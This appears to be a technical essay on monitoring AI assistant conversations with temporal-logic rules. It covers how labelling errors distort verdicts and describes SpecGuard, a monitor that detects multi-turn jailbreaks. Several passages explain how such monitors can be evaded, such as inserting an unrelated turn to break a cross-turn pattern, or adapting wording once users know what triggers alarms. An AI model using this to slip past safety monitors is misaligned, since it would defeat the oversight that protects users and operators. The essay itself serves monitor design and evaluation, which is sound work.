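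In the study of 105 replies, the labels from three versions of the prompt for the same model agreed with one another at an average κ of 0.75, while the final automated labels agreed with the human's at only 0.56. The model applied the categories fairly consistently, but not always as the human did.

### Which remedies help

According to Oesterling and colleagues, annotators may disagree because they misunderstand the task, the policy is unclear, or they hold different values. The researchers found all three causes in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some raters marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the task was to judge the reply. Better instructions can correct this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting the user, and the policy didn't say whether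 changing the subject was enough.

*ask_human* could be defined as true if the current message asks for contact with a person now or accepts an offer of it. The shop would then add rulings on boundary cases. For example, "Are you a human?" is false, "I'm getting nowhere with a machine" is true, and a conditional request belongs under *ask_if_fails*. Counting the complaint about the machine as a request is a business decision, and a sensible one if an unnecessary offer of a transfer does less harm than an ignored request.

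When He and colleagues told all five models to follow the same approach to interpreting the five most disputed rules, such as reading them narrowly, most approaches made the models agree more often. Only a few approaches helped on the rule about humanity's benefit. Rewriting unclear rules also made judgements more consistent.

Rewording a definition can change the labels even when the meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked models to judge records of agents' behaviour under differently worded policies. Changing from a strict policy to a lenient one reversed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction. But moving the exceptions to the front of the policy, without changing its meaning, reversed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond its normal variation between runs. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such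 excess. A company that edits a definition should therefore rerun the labeller on a fixed set of messages, even if the edit looks cosmetic.

Weng and colleagues also use ASSEBench, a benchmark that offers a practical way to find unsettled cases. Each record in its safety section has one human label under a strict reading and one under a lenient reading, and the two labels differ for only about 10% of the records. A shop could label a sample of its own dialogues under both readings and write boundary cases for the messages whose labels change.

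An ambiguous proposition can be split into several that are easier to label. For example, "warmly greets" can become *greets*, *uses_name* and *acknowledges_problem*, but an assistant can do all three in a cold tone, and "Good to hear from you again!" can be warm without a name. Splitting works better for "asks for a human", because separate propositions for a direct request, a conditional request and a complaint about machines cover most of what the shop cares about.

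A labeling scheme can include an "unknown" value for borderline cases. Annotators for *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of safety decisions about images and text, could answer "uncertain" to some questions. Experts in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate phones, could attach an ambiguity flag to a label. Such a value records which cases are borderline, and a monitor can propagate it when evaluating the formula, but annotators can still disagree about where it applies. *TAF-MED* (2026) places the category "leaky" between safe and unsafe medical replies, and reports disagreements both between safe and leaky and between leaky and unsafe.

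Using several annotators reveals disagreement, but someone still has to choose a rule for combining their labels. Areias and colleagues labeled a conversation risky if any psychologist considered it risky. When they switched to a majority vote, their system's precision on harm to others (the share of its alarms that were correct) fell from 0.84 to 0.55, even though its output was the same. The results for self-harm hardly changed, presumably because the psychologists agreed more about it.

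A majority vote can also erase a consistent minority view. In one DICES conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later responded with friendly remarks about nature and a question about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Collecting more votes can't establish which group is right. If the difference concerns values, the company has to decide whose judgement its rule should follow and should record that decision.

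In *Guarding with Judgment*, two human annotators agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 decisions to allow, warn, review or refuse. The researchers sent every disagreement to another reviewer, along with 932 cases in which the annotators agreed but a model's label differed. In total, 4,964 decisions, or about 18%, needed further review. Sending that many decisions to a person is practical in a research project but not in a live chat.

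For *ask_human* there is a cheaper solution, which is to ask the customer. If the message is unclear, the assistant can reply, "Would you like me to connect you to a colleague?", and the answer will usually settle the label one step later. With *maybe_ask* for unclear messages and *clarify* for the question, the rule is

G(maybe_ask → (clarify ∨ handover))

If the assistant answers an ambiguous message with a clarifying question, the labeller only has to recognise that question, and the automated labeller in the study of 105 replies did well on this category. Staff can label the cases that remain unclear and add their rulings to the definition, so that similar messages get the same label. Clarifying questions don't help with labels such as warmth, because an assistant can't reasonably ask whether its greeting was warm.

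### The formalism trap

Even a label that everybody agrees on can fail to capture the full meaning of a social concept. Selbst and co-authors call this failure of formal representations the "formalism trap", and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their own method risks it. They add that a formula reflects choices about what to monitor and whose interests come first. A shop that defines good service as Rule B will learn that every request led to a handover, but not that the colleagues were rude or that customers in distress never asked for one. If managers reward the measured behaviour, meeting the definition may gradually replace the concern for good service that led to it.

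Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a school district in Iowa that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen library books under a law against depictions of "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that. They argue that agreement among models could make this problem worse, because it would suggest that the term had only one reasonable meaning. The same criticism applies to rewriting rules until the models agree, since the rewriting may settle a moral question that nobody noticed.

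Explicit criteria give people something to dispute. Alamdari and colleagues cite Lam and co-authors, who argue that audits need explicit, verifiable criteria instead of vague assessments of whether a system is "fair" or "safe". If a published definition says that "Are you a human?" doesn't count as asking for a human, a consumer group can argue that it should and calculate how many past verdicts would change. A model that judges whether a shop "treats customers well" also has to settle whether this counts as a request, but its answer is much harder to find. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object mainly to interpretations that have no identifiable author and no procedure for appeal. A signed, published definition can name its author and provide a way to appeal.

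This reply is convincing only if outsiders can read the definitions and the company has some reason to change them. A private list of propositions is no easier to contest than a private prompt. The reply is also weaker for needs nobody listed, because critics have no entry to point to.

Some concepts lose more meaning than others when they are formally defined. "Asks for a human" keeps much of its meaning, since a ruling or a question to the customer can settle most of the difficult cases. "Warmly greets" loses most of its meaning. In the rule from Alamdari and colleagues, the monitor can check that the identification number comes before the rest of the conversation, while people judge the warmth from a sample of transcripts.

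## What labelling errors do to the verdict

TRAC's soundness theorem covers only the trace and doesn't guarantee that the trace matches the conversation. If the labelling function misses a payment, the monitor correctly reports that the trace violates Rule A, but the shop gets a false alarm because the conversation itself followed the rule. Depending on the formula, a single wrong label can cause a permanent false alarm or one that clears a few steps later.

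### From wrong labels to wrong verdicts

Take the rule that the assistant never promises a refund, G ¬promise, and an assistant that complies with it. If the labeller wrongly assigns *promise* with probability f at each step, independently of the other steps, all n labels are correct with probability (1 − f)^n. One false label is enough for a violation, so the probability of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

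With f = 1% and n = 100, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep false alarms below 5% of such conversations, the labeller could make this mistake at only about one step in 1,950. The chance of missing a single real promise does not grow with the length of the conversation, because it depends only on whether the labeller errs at that step.

If violations are rare, most alarms are then false. In a set of 1,000 conversations of 100 steps, where ten contain a real promise, about 628 of the other 990 produce a false alarm. Even if the monitor detects all ten promises, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

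Rule A, (¬ship) W pay, reacts differently. Suppose the customer pays once and the assistant ships later, at step s. The labeller misses a payment with probability m and invents one with probability f at any other step, while the labels for *ship* are always correct. A false alarm requires a missed payment and no invented one at any of the other s − 1 steps up to the shipment, so its probability is

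m(1 − f)^(s−1).

For the shop dialogue, with shipment at step 5, m = 5% and f = 1%, this comes to 4.8%.

If the assistant ships at step s without any payment, a false *pay* label at or before that step hides the violation of Rule A. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − f)^s, which is 4.9% for a shipment at step 5 and 33% at step 40. The residual formula becomes "true" at the false label and stays true, so the monitor never reports the violation. Under "never promise", by contrast, false positives cause false alarms.

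Rule B can recover from some errors. If the labeller wrongly marks a request for a human, the monitor carries F handover forward until the next real handover removes it. In a 30-step dialogue with no requests and a 1% chance of a false request label at each step, the dialogue ends with a false violation in 26% of cases (1 − 0.99^30) if there is no handover. If the assistant hands over to a colleague at step 25 anyway, only false request labels in the last five steps matter, and the figure falls to 4.9%. A false handover label is more harmful because it cancels every outstanding request.

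### Correlated errors

Labelling errors are seldom independent. If a customer keeps quoting the shop's refund policy, a labeller that mistakes the first quotation for a promise will probably mistake the others too. With the same average error rate of 1% per step, the false-alarm rate for "never promise" over 100 steps can be almost anything:

| How the errors fall | Conversations with a false alarm |
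|---|---|
| All steps of a conversation are wrong together | 1% |
| Errors come in blocks of ten steps | 9.6% |
| Each step is independent | 63% |
| Every conversation contains exactly one error | 100% |

In general, the rate lies between f and nf (or 100%, if nf is larger). The per-step labeller accuracy that researchers usually publish therefore does not determine how often the monitor will be wrong, so the designer has to measure errors over whole conversations.

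When labelling errors cluster, fewer conversations have a false alarm, but repetition becomes less useful. Suppose a designer runs the labeller three times at each step and takes the majority answer. If errors are independent, a 1% error rate falls to 0.03%, and the false-alarm rate over 100 steps falls from 63% to 2.9%. The vote doesn't help when the model misreads the same sentence all three times. Similarly, when the assistant mentions a payment twice, a labeller with a 5% miss rate and independent errors would miss both mentions in 0.25% of cases, but one that doesn't recognise the name of the payment service will always miss both.

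### Noise that a formula can survive

Engineers had to deal with unreliable traces long before language models, because a monitor often runs on a different machine from the system it checks. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, give the example of a Mars rover whose data reach Earth out of order, with some low-priority messages arriving days late. They study four kinds of noise. A step can be lost, repeated or corrupted (replaced by any other set of propositions), or two neighbouring steps can swap places.

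Each kind of noise is a set of pairs (σ, σ′), where σ is the original finite trace and σ′ a trace that the monitor might receive instead. Using three-valued verdicts, Kauffman and colleagues define two properties:

- A formula is **immune** to the noise if σ and σ′ have the same verdict for every pair.
- A verdict v is **trustworthy** if, for every pair, a verdict of v on σ′ implies a verdict of v on σ.

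Lost steps show why the weaker property is useful. Losing steps cannot add a promise to a trace, so if the monitor receives a trace containing a promise, the original trace contained it too. A "violated" verdict for "never promise" is therefore trustworthy. The formula is still not immune, because the only step with a promise may be lost.

The table matches the four kinds of noise to conversations and applies the definitions to two rules.

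| Noise | Counterpart in a conversation | Never promise | Rule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted step | a wrong label | no trustworthy verdict | no trustworthy verdict |
| lost step | a turn missing from the record | "violated" is trustworthy | no trustworthy verdict |
| repeated step | a turn split in two, with the same labels on both halves | immune | immune |
| swapped steps | an event recognised one step late | immune | only "not yet decided" is trustworthy |

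Rule B is formally immune to every kind of error, because its three-valued verdict is always "not yet decided". Kauffman and colleagues call such immunity trivial. The verdict when the dialogue closes is more useful but more fragile, because losing the step that contains the handover can reverse it.

The most important result for language concerns corrupted steps. If a formula can receive more than one verdict, there is some trace where a single wrong step changes the verdict. Such a formula has two traces of equal length with different verdicts, and if we change one into the other a step at a time, the verdict must change at some step. No such formula can therefore protect a monitor from arbitrary wrong labels.

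Kauffman and colleagues prove that a formula immune to one error of a given kind is immune to any number of them. If one error never changes the verdict, a second error applied to the resulting trace doesn't change it either.

The negative result assumes that any label can turn into any other, but real labellers are often more predictable. Kauffman and colleagues suggest that practitioners use what they know about a channel to define narrower kinds of noise, and they give an algorithm that checks an automaton for immunity. For Rule A, suppose that *ship* comes from the order system and is always right, while a language model supplies *pay*. If the model sometimes misses payments but never reports one that didn't happen, "satisfied" is trustworthy and "violated" is not. If it sometimes reports payments that didn't happen but never misses one, only "violated" is trustworthy. A designer can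 therefore choose which verdict to rely on by making the labeller strict or lenient about *pay*.

In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) express these ideas in a single logic and correct some of the earlier claims. They also prove that enough lost, corrupted and repeated steps can turn any non-empty trace into any other. A guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on either the kind of error or the number of errors.

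### Split turns and late recognition

Formulas without "next" are immune to repeated steps. Kauffman and colleagues credit the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with showing that such formulas cannot distinguish traces that differ only in repetitions. To see why, suppose that steps i and i+1 have the same labels. Any formula without "next" then has the same truth value at both steps. This is obvious for propositions, and "not" and "or" preserve it. For φ U ψ, assume that it already holds for φ and ψ. There are then three cases:

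- If φ U ψ is true at i because ψ is true at i, then ψ is also true at i+1, and so is φ U ψ.
- If φ U ψ is true at i because ψ becomes true later, the same later step makes it true at i+1.
- If φ U ψ is true at i+1, then either ψ is true there, and hence at i, or φ is true there, and hence at i, which extends the "until" back by one step.

Deleting one of two identical consecutive steps doesn't change the verdict on a formula without the next-step operator X. It can change the verdict on a formula with X, because X p refers to the second copy when evaluated at the first, and to whatever follows when evaluated at the second. For example, the trace {maybe_ask}, {clarify} complies with the rule G(maybe_ask → X clarify). If the customer sends the unclear message in two parts and both are labelled maybe_ask, the trace becomes {maybe_ask}, {maybe_ask}, {clarify}, which violates the rule because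 clarify doesn't immediately follow the first maybe_ask.

The theorem applies only when both halves of a split turn get the same labels. Splitting a turn into "Could I speak" and "to a person?" will more likely give {}, {ask_human}, which inserts an empty step. That step doesn't change the verdicts on Rules A and B either, but it violates G disclose, the rule that every reply discloses that it comes from an AI.

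Late recognition is harmless unless it changes the order of events that the formula depends on. Suppose the customer pays at step 1 and the assistant ships at step 3.

| *pay* recognised | Trace | Rule A |
|---|---|---|
| on time | {pay}, {}, {ship} | satisfied at step 1 |
| one step late | {}, {pay}, {ship} | satisfied at step 2 |
| two steps late | {}, {}, {pay, ship} | satisfied at step 3 |
| three steps late | {}, {}, {ship}, {pay} | violated at step 3 |

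Kauffman and colleagues ignore delays in the verdict and treat the first three rows as equivalent. This is reasonable for an audit, but a live monitor that allows a shipment only if it registered a payment at an earlier step would delay the customer's order in the third row.

### Requiring more than one sighting

The remaining repairs change what the monitor does with doubtful labels. They draw on research on noisy monitoring in spacecraft, distributed systems and similar settings, and the works named here report no tests on language models' conversations. Alamdari and colleagues do test on records of language-model agents, but they give the monitor ordinary true-or-false labels. They allow for noise by resetting the monitor after each verdict, so a user can count how often a rule is violated and monitor for what they call "reasonable compliance".

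Ferguson and colleagues prove that if at most l steps have wrong labels and the monitor finds a proposition at k + l steps, the proposition was really true at k steps or more. For "never promise", k is 1, so a monitor that allows for two wrong labels should raise the alarm the third time it detects a promise. They also prove that no LTL formula that is more sensitive gives the same guarantee.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about immunity, because the monitor now checks the trace for a different formula ("three promises") from the one the shop cares about ("one promise"). As a result, up to four real promises may go unreported, two that the labeller recognised and two that it missed. Even if the labeller finds no promises, that doesn't prove compliance, since it may have missed as many as two.

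A labeller doesn't come with a fixed limit on its errors, so the designer has to estimate how often it will exceed l. With independent false labels at 1% of 100 steps, the binomial distribution gives these rates for a compliant assistant:

| Sightings needed for an alarm | Wrong labels allowed for (l) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.8% |

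Correlated errors make this calculation inaccurate. For example, the customer who quotes the refund policy may produce four false sightings in a row. Splitting a turn can also add a sighting, because "at least three times" needs the "next" operator to separate occurrences, and repeating a state can change the verdict of such a formula.

Two imperfect records together can establish more than either does alone. Suppose the order log swapped at most one pair of neighbouring steps, and the labeller got at most one step wrong. Both records read "pay, pack, ship", with one event per step. If the log had swapped two of these three steps, the labeller would have got both wrong, which is more than the one error allowed. By a theorem of Ferguson and colleagues, the real order must therefore begin with "pay, pack". The position of "ship" remains uncertain because the log may have swapped it with a fourth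 step.

Graded verdicts also reduce the effect of a single error. In the five-valued logic of Mascle and colleagues, one missed disclosure rules out only the best of the five values for G disclose. But the values measure how badly a trace violates a rule and don't account for how reliable the labels are, so one real lapse and one labelling error get the same grade.

### Carrying "unknown" through the formula

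If a labeller can answer "unknown", the monitor needs a way to use that answer. It can't treat "unknown" as "not yet decided", because "not yet decided" means that the outcome depends on future steps, while an unknown label is a gap in the past. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) makes the same point about distributed systems, where the usual third truth value is not enough if the monitor receives information over unreliable channels. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, define a three-valued semantics for delayed and lost messages. Their prototype handles hundreds of events per second when messages arrive out of order.

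With an automaton, the designer can track every state the monitor might be in. For Rule A, the states are *waiting*, *paid* and *breached*. In this example, the labeller can't determine whether "That should have gone through now" at step 2 reports a payment.

| Step | Labels | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | waiting |
| 2 | *pay* unknown | waiting or paid |
| 3 | {ship} | breached or paid |

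The monitor reports that Rule A may have been violated and that the answer depends on step 2, so staff have to check only one message. If the payment system had confirmed a charge between steps 2 and 3, the only possible state would have been *paid*, and the doubt about step 2 would no longer have mattered. The list of possible states never grows beyond three, however many labels are unknown.

If the monitor knows that a turn is missing from the record, it can likewise allow for every set of labels the turn might have had. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) develops this approach for ordinary programs. It builds monitors from an explicit model of what may have been lost, because treating an incomplete record as complete can hide a violation or produce a false one.

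The method assumes that the labeller's definite answers are correct, so it doesn't protect against confident mistakes. It can also give many inconclusive verdicts. If *pay* is unknown at 2% of steps, independently, the verdict on an assistant that ships at step 40 without payment is inconclusive 55% of the time (1 − 0.98^40).

### Probabilities over monitor states

If the labeller returns probabilities, the monitor can compute how likely each state is. Let w, p and b be the probabilities of *waiting*, *paid* and *breached*. At each step, let a be the probability that payment occurred and c the probability that the assistant shipped, and treat the two as independent. The new values are

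w′ = w(1 − a)(1 − c)
p′ = p + wa
b′ = b + w(1 − a)c.

Suppose the customer writes "I've sent the money" at step 2, and the labeller gives this a 0.3 probability of being a payment. At step 4 the assistant thanks the customer for the payment, which the labeller scores at 0.9, and at step 5 the assistant certainly ships.

| After step | waiting | paid | breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
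| 4 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

A threshold of 0.5 on each label would have given the verdict "satisfied" and discarded the 7% probability of a violation. The table shows that probability, so the shop can weigh it against the cost of checking.

But the calculation treats every step as independent evidence. Many classifiers return a small positive score even for irrelevant messages. If the labeller gives *pay* a probability of 0.01 at each of 40 steps about the weather, p rises to 33%. A threshold of 0.5 would have avoided this error. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model for states that can be observed only indirectly, can correct for it by including how often customers pay and what scores the classifier gives when they don't, but the designer has to estimate those figures from labelled conversations.

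In Subjective LTL, Herd and colleagues have the designer choose explicitly how to treat repeated evidence. Suppose two messages each supply two observations in favour of *paid* and none against, with the constant W set to 2. Each message alone gives a belief of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5. Cumulative fusion, which suits independent evidence, adds the observations and raises belief to 0.67. Averaging fusion, which suits dependent evidence, leaves it at 0.5. If the monitor requires a belief of at least 0.6, the verdict depends on whether the designer treats the messages as independent.

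Their operators treat a proposition as a lasting hypothesis on which evidence accumulates. This suits *paid*, which stays true, better than *handover*, which happens at one moment. With cumulative fusion, ten steps without a handover count as evidence against "eventually handover" and can outweigh the evidence from the step when it happens. Once the evidence crosses the threshold, the monitor stops adding more, so an early mistake can still become permanent.

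### Thresholds set by cost

A probability of 7% calls for action if a missed violation costs enough. The monitor should raise an alarm when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds that of a false alarm. If q is the probability of a violation, this means

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss),

where C_false is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss that of a missed violation. Suppose an unpaid parcel costs the shop $60. If an alarm only asks a member of staff to spend $2 worth of time on a check, the threshold is 2/62, or 3.2%. If an alarm refuses to ship and annoys a paying customer, at a cost of $15, the threshold is 20%. A 7% probability therefore justifies the check but not the refusal.

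The shop can use the same rule with a labeller that gives only yes-or-no answers. Suppose 2% of shipments are unpaid, and the labeller misses 5% of payments but never reports a payment that wasn't made. Out of 1,000 shipments, the monitor flags the 20 unpaid ones and 49 of the 980 paid ones, so 29% of alarms are correct. That is above both thresholds, so the shop should hold flagged parcels even though most alarms are false. If only 0.5% of shipments were unpaid, 9% of alarms would be correct, and the shop should check flagged parcels instead of refusing to send them.

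These thresholds depend on the labeller's probabilities being accurate. If violations happen in 20% of the cases where the labeller gives a probability of 7%, the shop will ship many parcels it should have held.

### Calibrating alarms on whole conversations

Calibration can control false alarms even if the labeller's scores are not accurate probabilities. For "never promise", the designer collects n conversations that people have judged compliant and records the highest *promise* score in each. The designer then sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the alarm threshold to the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 conversations and α = 5%, this is the 95th score. If a new compliant conversation resembles those in the sample, its highest score exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%,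 averaged over possible samples.

Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. The inequality that lets a translation system decline doubtful formulas is based on the same kind of reasoning, but it was tested on translations, not on alarms about conversations.

The method scores whole conversations, so its guarantee holds however errors within a conversation are correlated. But the conversations must be comparable. A threshold set on 20-step chats will produce too many alarms in 200-step agent sessions, because the highest of 200 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 20. The guarantee also stops holding if users learn which wording triggers the alarm and adapt to it.

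A limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed violations. To limit the miss rate to 5%, the designer needs a sample of at least 19 conversations that really broke the rule. If 2% of shipments are unpaid, staff would have to check about 950 by hand to find 19.

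## Monitoring dialogues for harm that builds over several turns

The labelling errors considered so far are accidental, but in a multi-turn jailbreak the user deliberately hides a harmful aim and adapts each message to the model's last reply. SpecGuard, which Li and colleagues presented in October 2026, monitors dialogues for such attacks. It uses fixed text patterns for labelling and contains no trained model.

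### Fifteen propositions

Li and colleagues drew on safety policies, published studies of multi-turn attacks, and example dialogues from datasets such as WildChat-1M, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The policies and studies told them which facts to represent. The example dialogues helped them write and test the patterns that detect those facts. They accepted a proposition only if it passed four tests:

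1. The labeller can determine it from the dialogue so far.
2. It records an observation and not a verdict.
3. It separates at least one pair of similar dialogues that differ in safety.
4. Several formulas can use it, and the labeller can always link it to the text that supports it.

Fifteen propositions passed. The names below are slightly shortened.

| About | Proposition | True when |
|---|---|---|
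| history | *harm_context* | the current context concerns a harmful objective |
| history | *objective_source* | an earlier turn established the objective that a later turn refers to |
| user | *harmful_objective* | the message states or pursues a concrete harmful objective |
| user | *execution_request* | the user asks for actionable steps or operational parameters |
| user | *evasion* | the request uses a tactic such as a persona or an encoding |
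| user | *continuation* | the user asks to continue, complete or reuse earlier content |
| user | *escalation* | the request becomes more specific, committed or practical |
| user | *reference* | the user refers explicitly to an objective from an earlier turn |
| reply | *substantive* | the reply has real content and is not empty or generic |
| reply | *procedure* | the reply gives procedural or other concrete harmful detail |
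| reply | *method* | the reply names a specific method or mechanism |
| reply | *enablement* | the reply makes action possible, for example with a workaround |
| reply | *targeted* | the reply contains harmful content about a particular target, claim or group |
| reply | *partial* | the reply gives incomplete help that may support later escalation |
| reply | *refusal* | the reply effectively withholds the harmful help |

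Some of these are close to failing the second test because the definitions of *procedure* and *targeted* both contain the word "harmful". The labeller therefore has to judge harm before any formula is applied. Li and colleagues ban eleven verdict-like facts, such as "harmful delivery", from the trace, and they confirmed that adding banned facts to 5,000 random traces changed no verdict. This shows that the software discards the banned names, but it still accepts a similar fact, "harmful action details delivered", as evidence for *procedure*.

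### From text patterns to labels

The labeller starts with 52 text matchers, which look for words, phrases and structures such as numbered lists in windows of up to three neighbouring pieces of text. Eight detect kinds of request, seven detect evasion and changes of intent, seven detect what a reply delivers, and six detect objectives and targets. Another six detect negation, scope and speech acts, five detect procedures, five detect refusals, four detect harmful domains, and four detect parameters or code. A passage counts as specific detail only if it combines a word from a harmful domain with procedural language and with a parameter or a piece of code.

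In the second stage, six further matchers connect a request to earlier turns. If a user writes "continue", the labeller links this to an earlier objective only if that objective is still active and belongs to the same risk family, such as financial crime.

The third stage determines which facts to accept. A reply counts as detailed assistance only if the user is asking for something practical, either directly or through a link to an earlier objective. The reply must also contain specific procedural detail and not be an effective refusal. The labeller therefore connects the reply to the request, and the request to its history, before any formula is checked, so little more is needed to find a violation.

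### Ten forbidden patterns

All ten formulas require a reply with substantive content, so a harmful request alone never raises an alarm. Seven of them use the abbreviation

D = substantive ∧ (procedure ∨ method ∨ enablement ∨ targeted) ∧ ¬refusal,

which means that the reply gives detailed help.

| No. | Formula | Forbidden pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F(harmful_objective ∧ execution_request ∧ substantive ∧ procedure ∧ ¬refusal) | a harmful request answered with a procedure |
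| 2 | F(harm_context ∧ substantive ∧ method ∧ ¬refusal) | a specific method given in a harmful context |
| 3 | F(harmful_objective ∧ execution_request ∧ substantive ∧ (enablement ∨ targeted) ∧ ¬refusal) | a harmful request answered with enabling or targeted content |
| 4 | F(harmful_objective ∧ evasion ∧ D) | an evasive harmful request answered in detail |
| 5 | F(harmful_objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ D)) | detailed help when the user continues a harmful objective |
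| 6 | F(harmful_objective ∧ X(escalation ∧ D)) | detailed help when the user escalates it |
| 7 | F(refusal ∧ X((continuation ∨ reference) ∧ D)) | a refusal, then detailed help after a renewed request |
| 8 | F(partial ∧ X((continuation ∨ escalation) ∧ D)) | partial help, then detailed help |
| 9 | F(objective_source ∧ X((continuation ∨ reference) ∧ D)) | detailed help when the user returns to an earlier objective |
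| 10 | F(harm_context ∧ D ∧ X(harm_context ∧ D)) | detailed help in two consecutive turns |

Formulas 1 to 4 concern a single turn, and formulas 5 to 10 concern two adjacent turns. Each formula describes a forbidden pattern, so a dialogue breaks the rule when the formula becomes true. No later turn can undo a completed pattern, which makes each rule a safety property.

SpecGuard compiles each formula into an automaton. For formula 5, it has three states:

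| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| searching | *pending* if the turn contains harmful_objective; otherwise *searching* |
| pending | *matched* if the turn contains continuation and D is true; otherwise *pending* if it contains harmful_objective; otherwise *searching* |
| matched | always *matched* |

Suppose a user states a harmful aim at turn 1 and the assistant refuses. The labels are {harmful_objective, refusal}, and the automaton moves to *pending*. At turn 2 the user asks the assistant to continue, and it supplies steps. The labels {continuation, substantive, procedure} make D true, so the automaton moves to *matched*. The witness lists both turns, the propositions that matched and the words that produced them.

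If the user instead chats about the weather at turn 2 and asks the assistant to go on at turn 3, the empty label set at turn 2 sends the automaton back to *searching*, so the help at turn 3 no longer completes the pattern. All six cross-turn formulas have this weakness because they use "next". Formula 9 can still flag the dialogue, but only if the labeller keeps *objective_source* true during the idle turn. The formulas relate each turn only to the one before it, so the history propositions have to record anything earlier.

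### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 dialogues. SafeDialBench has a Chinese and an English part, and a dialogue counts as harmful if the assistant violates a safety rule. SafeMTData contains harmless dialogues and dialogues produced by ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack method. They used the same propositions, patterns and formulas for all three benchmarks.

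The main measure is F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful dialogues that raise an alarm) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

| Benchmark | Dialogues | Harmful | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Best guard model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 1,981 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.759 |
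| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 2,005 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.652 |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 1,680 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.717 |

The system is also fast. With four worker processes on an Apple M4 processor, it averaged 13.8 milliseconds per turn on the English benchmark.

The comparison with guard models favours SpecGuard because it received the whole dialogue history, while the four rivals, open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, received each turn alone. A dialogue counted as flagged if they flagged any turn. Li and colleagues did not test a large general-purpose model that reads the whole dialogue. The closest rival that retains information across turns is SafeDream, which accumulates a learned safety estimate. SafeDream's reported F1 scores were 0.901 on SafeDialBench and 0.904 on SafeMTData, against 0.962 (averaged over the two languages) and 0.939 for SpecGuard.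 SpecGuard's lead over SafeDream is much smaller than its lead of 0.22 to 0.29 over the guard models, though the test conditions differed.

Li and colleagues also compare AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful dialogue gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On SafeMTData, they report an AUC of 0.444 for the guard model WildGuard, which is worse than chance. But WildGuard flagged 53.9% of the harmful dialogues and only 2.2% of the harmless ones. Any score that produces those alarms with a threshold has an AUC of at least 0.527 (0.539 × 0.978). The guard models' AUC figures must therefore come from a different score from the one that triggers their alarms, so they are poor evidence for SpecGuard's advantage.

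### How much the cross-turn formulas contribute

In a fairer test, Li and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed only the formulas. They ran the four same-turn formulas, the six cross-turn formulas, and all ten together on the same traces.

| Benchmark | F1, same-turn only | F1, cross-turn only | F1, all ten | Harmful dialogues gained | False alarms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.975 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 25 | 1 |
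| SafeDialBench, English | 0.899 | 0.930 | 0.942 | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 0.877 | 0.859 | 0.939 | 184 | 5 |

The cross-turn formulas are worth including because they find 381 more harmful dialogues while adding only 20 false alarms. They make little difference on the Chinese benchmark, though, and the four same-turn formulas alone beat the best guard model by 0.16 to 0.25 on all three benchmarks. Most of SpecGuard's lead therefore doesn't come from comparing adjacent turns in a formula.

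The result may still depend on information from earlier turns. Formula 2 counts as a same-turn formula, but *harm_context* summarises earlier turns, and the labeller may also read the history when it labels the user propositions. The experiment therefore measures what the "next" operator adds after the labeller has already tracked much of the history. Measuring the full value of history would require a run with a labeller that reads only the current turn, which Li and colleagues do not report.

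The benchmarks may also contain too few cases in which order matters. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about attacks on agents. A set of keyword rules would have given the same verdicts as generic temporal rules on existing benchmarks, because the recorded traces mostly lack the approvals, timestamps and state changes that temporal rules need.

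The dialogues average about five turns. SpecGuard did slightly better on dialogues of five or more turns than on those of three or four, but this is little evidence of how it would do over 40 turns. If each turn independently had the false alarm rate that the English results imply, about 60% of harmless 40-turn dialogues would raise at least one false alarm. Correlated errors would probably lower that figure, but nobody has measured the actual rate.

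### Right verdicts from wrong labels

Li and colleagues prove that each automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy its formula. They also replayed 1,652 witnesses from random traces without failure. Both results take the labels as given, and the paper does not report how accurate the labels are for any of the fifteen propositions. The detection scores are the only test of the labeller, and they measure it together with the formulas.

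A monitor that detects attacks well may still label turns incorrectly. If the labeller mistakes a harmless paragraph for a harmful procedure in a dialogue that happens to be an attack, the alarm is correct, but a reviewer who relies on its witness will look at the wrong turn.

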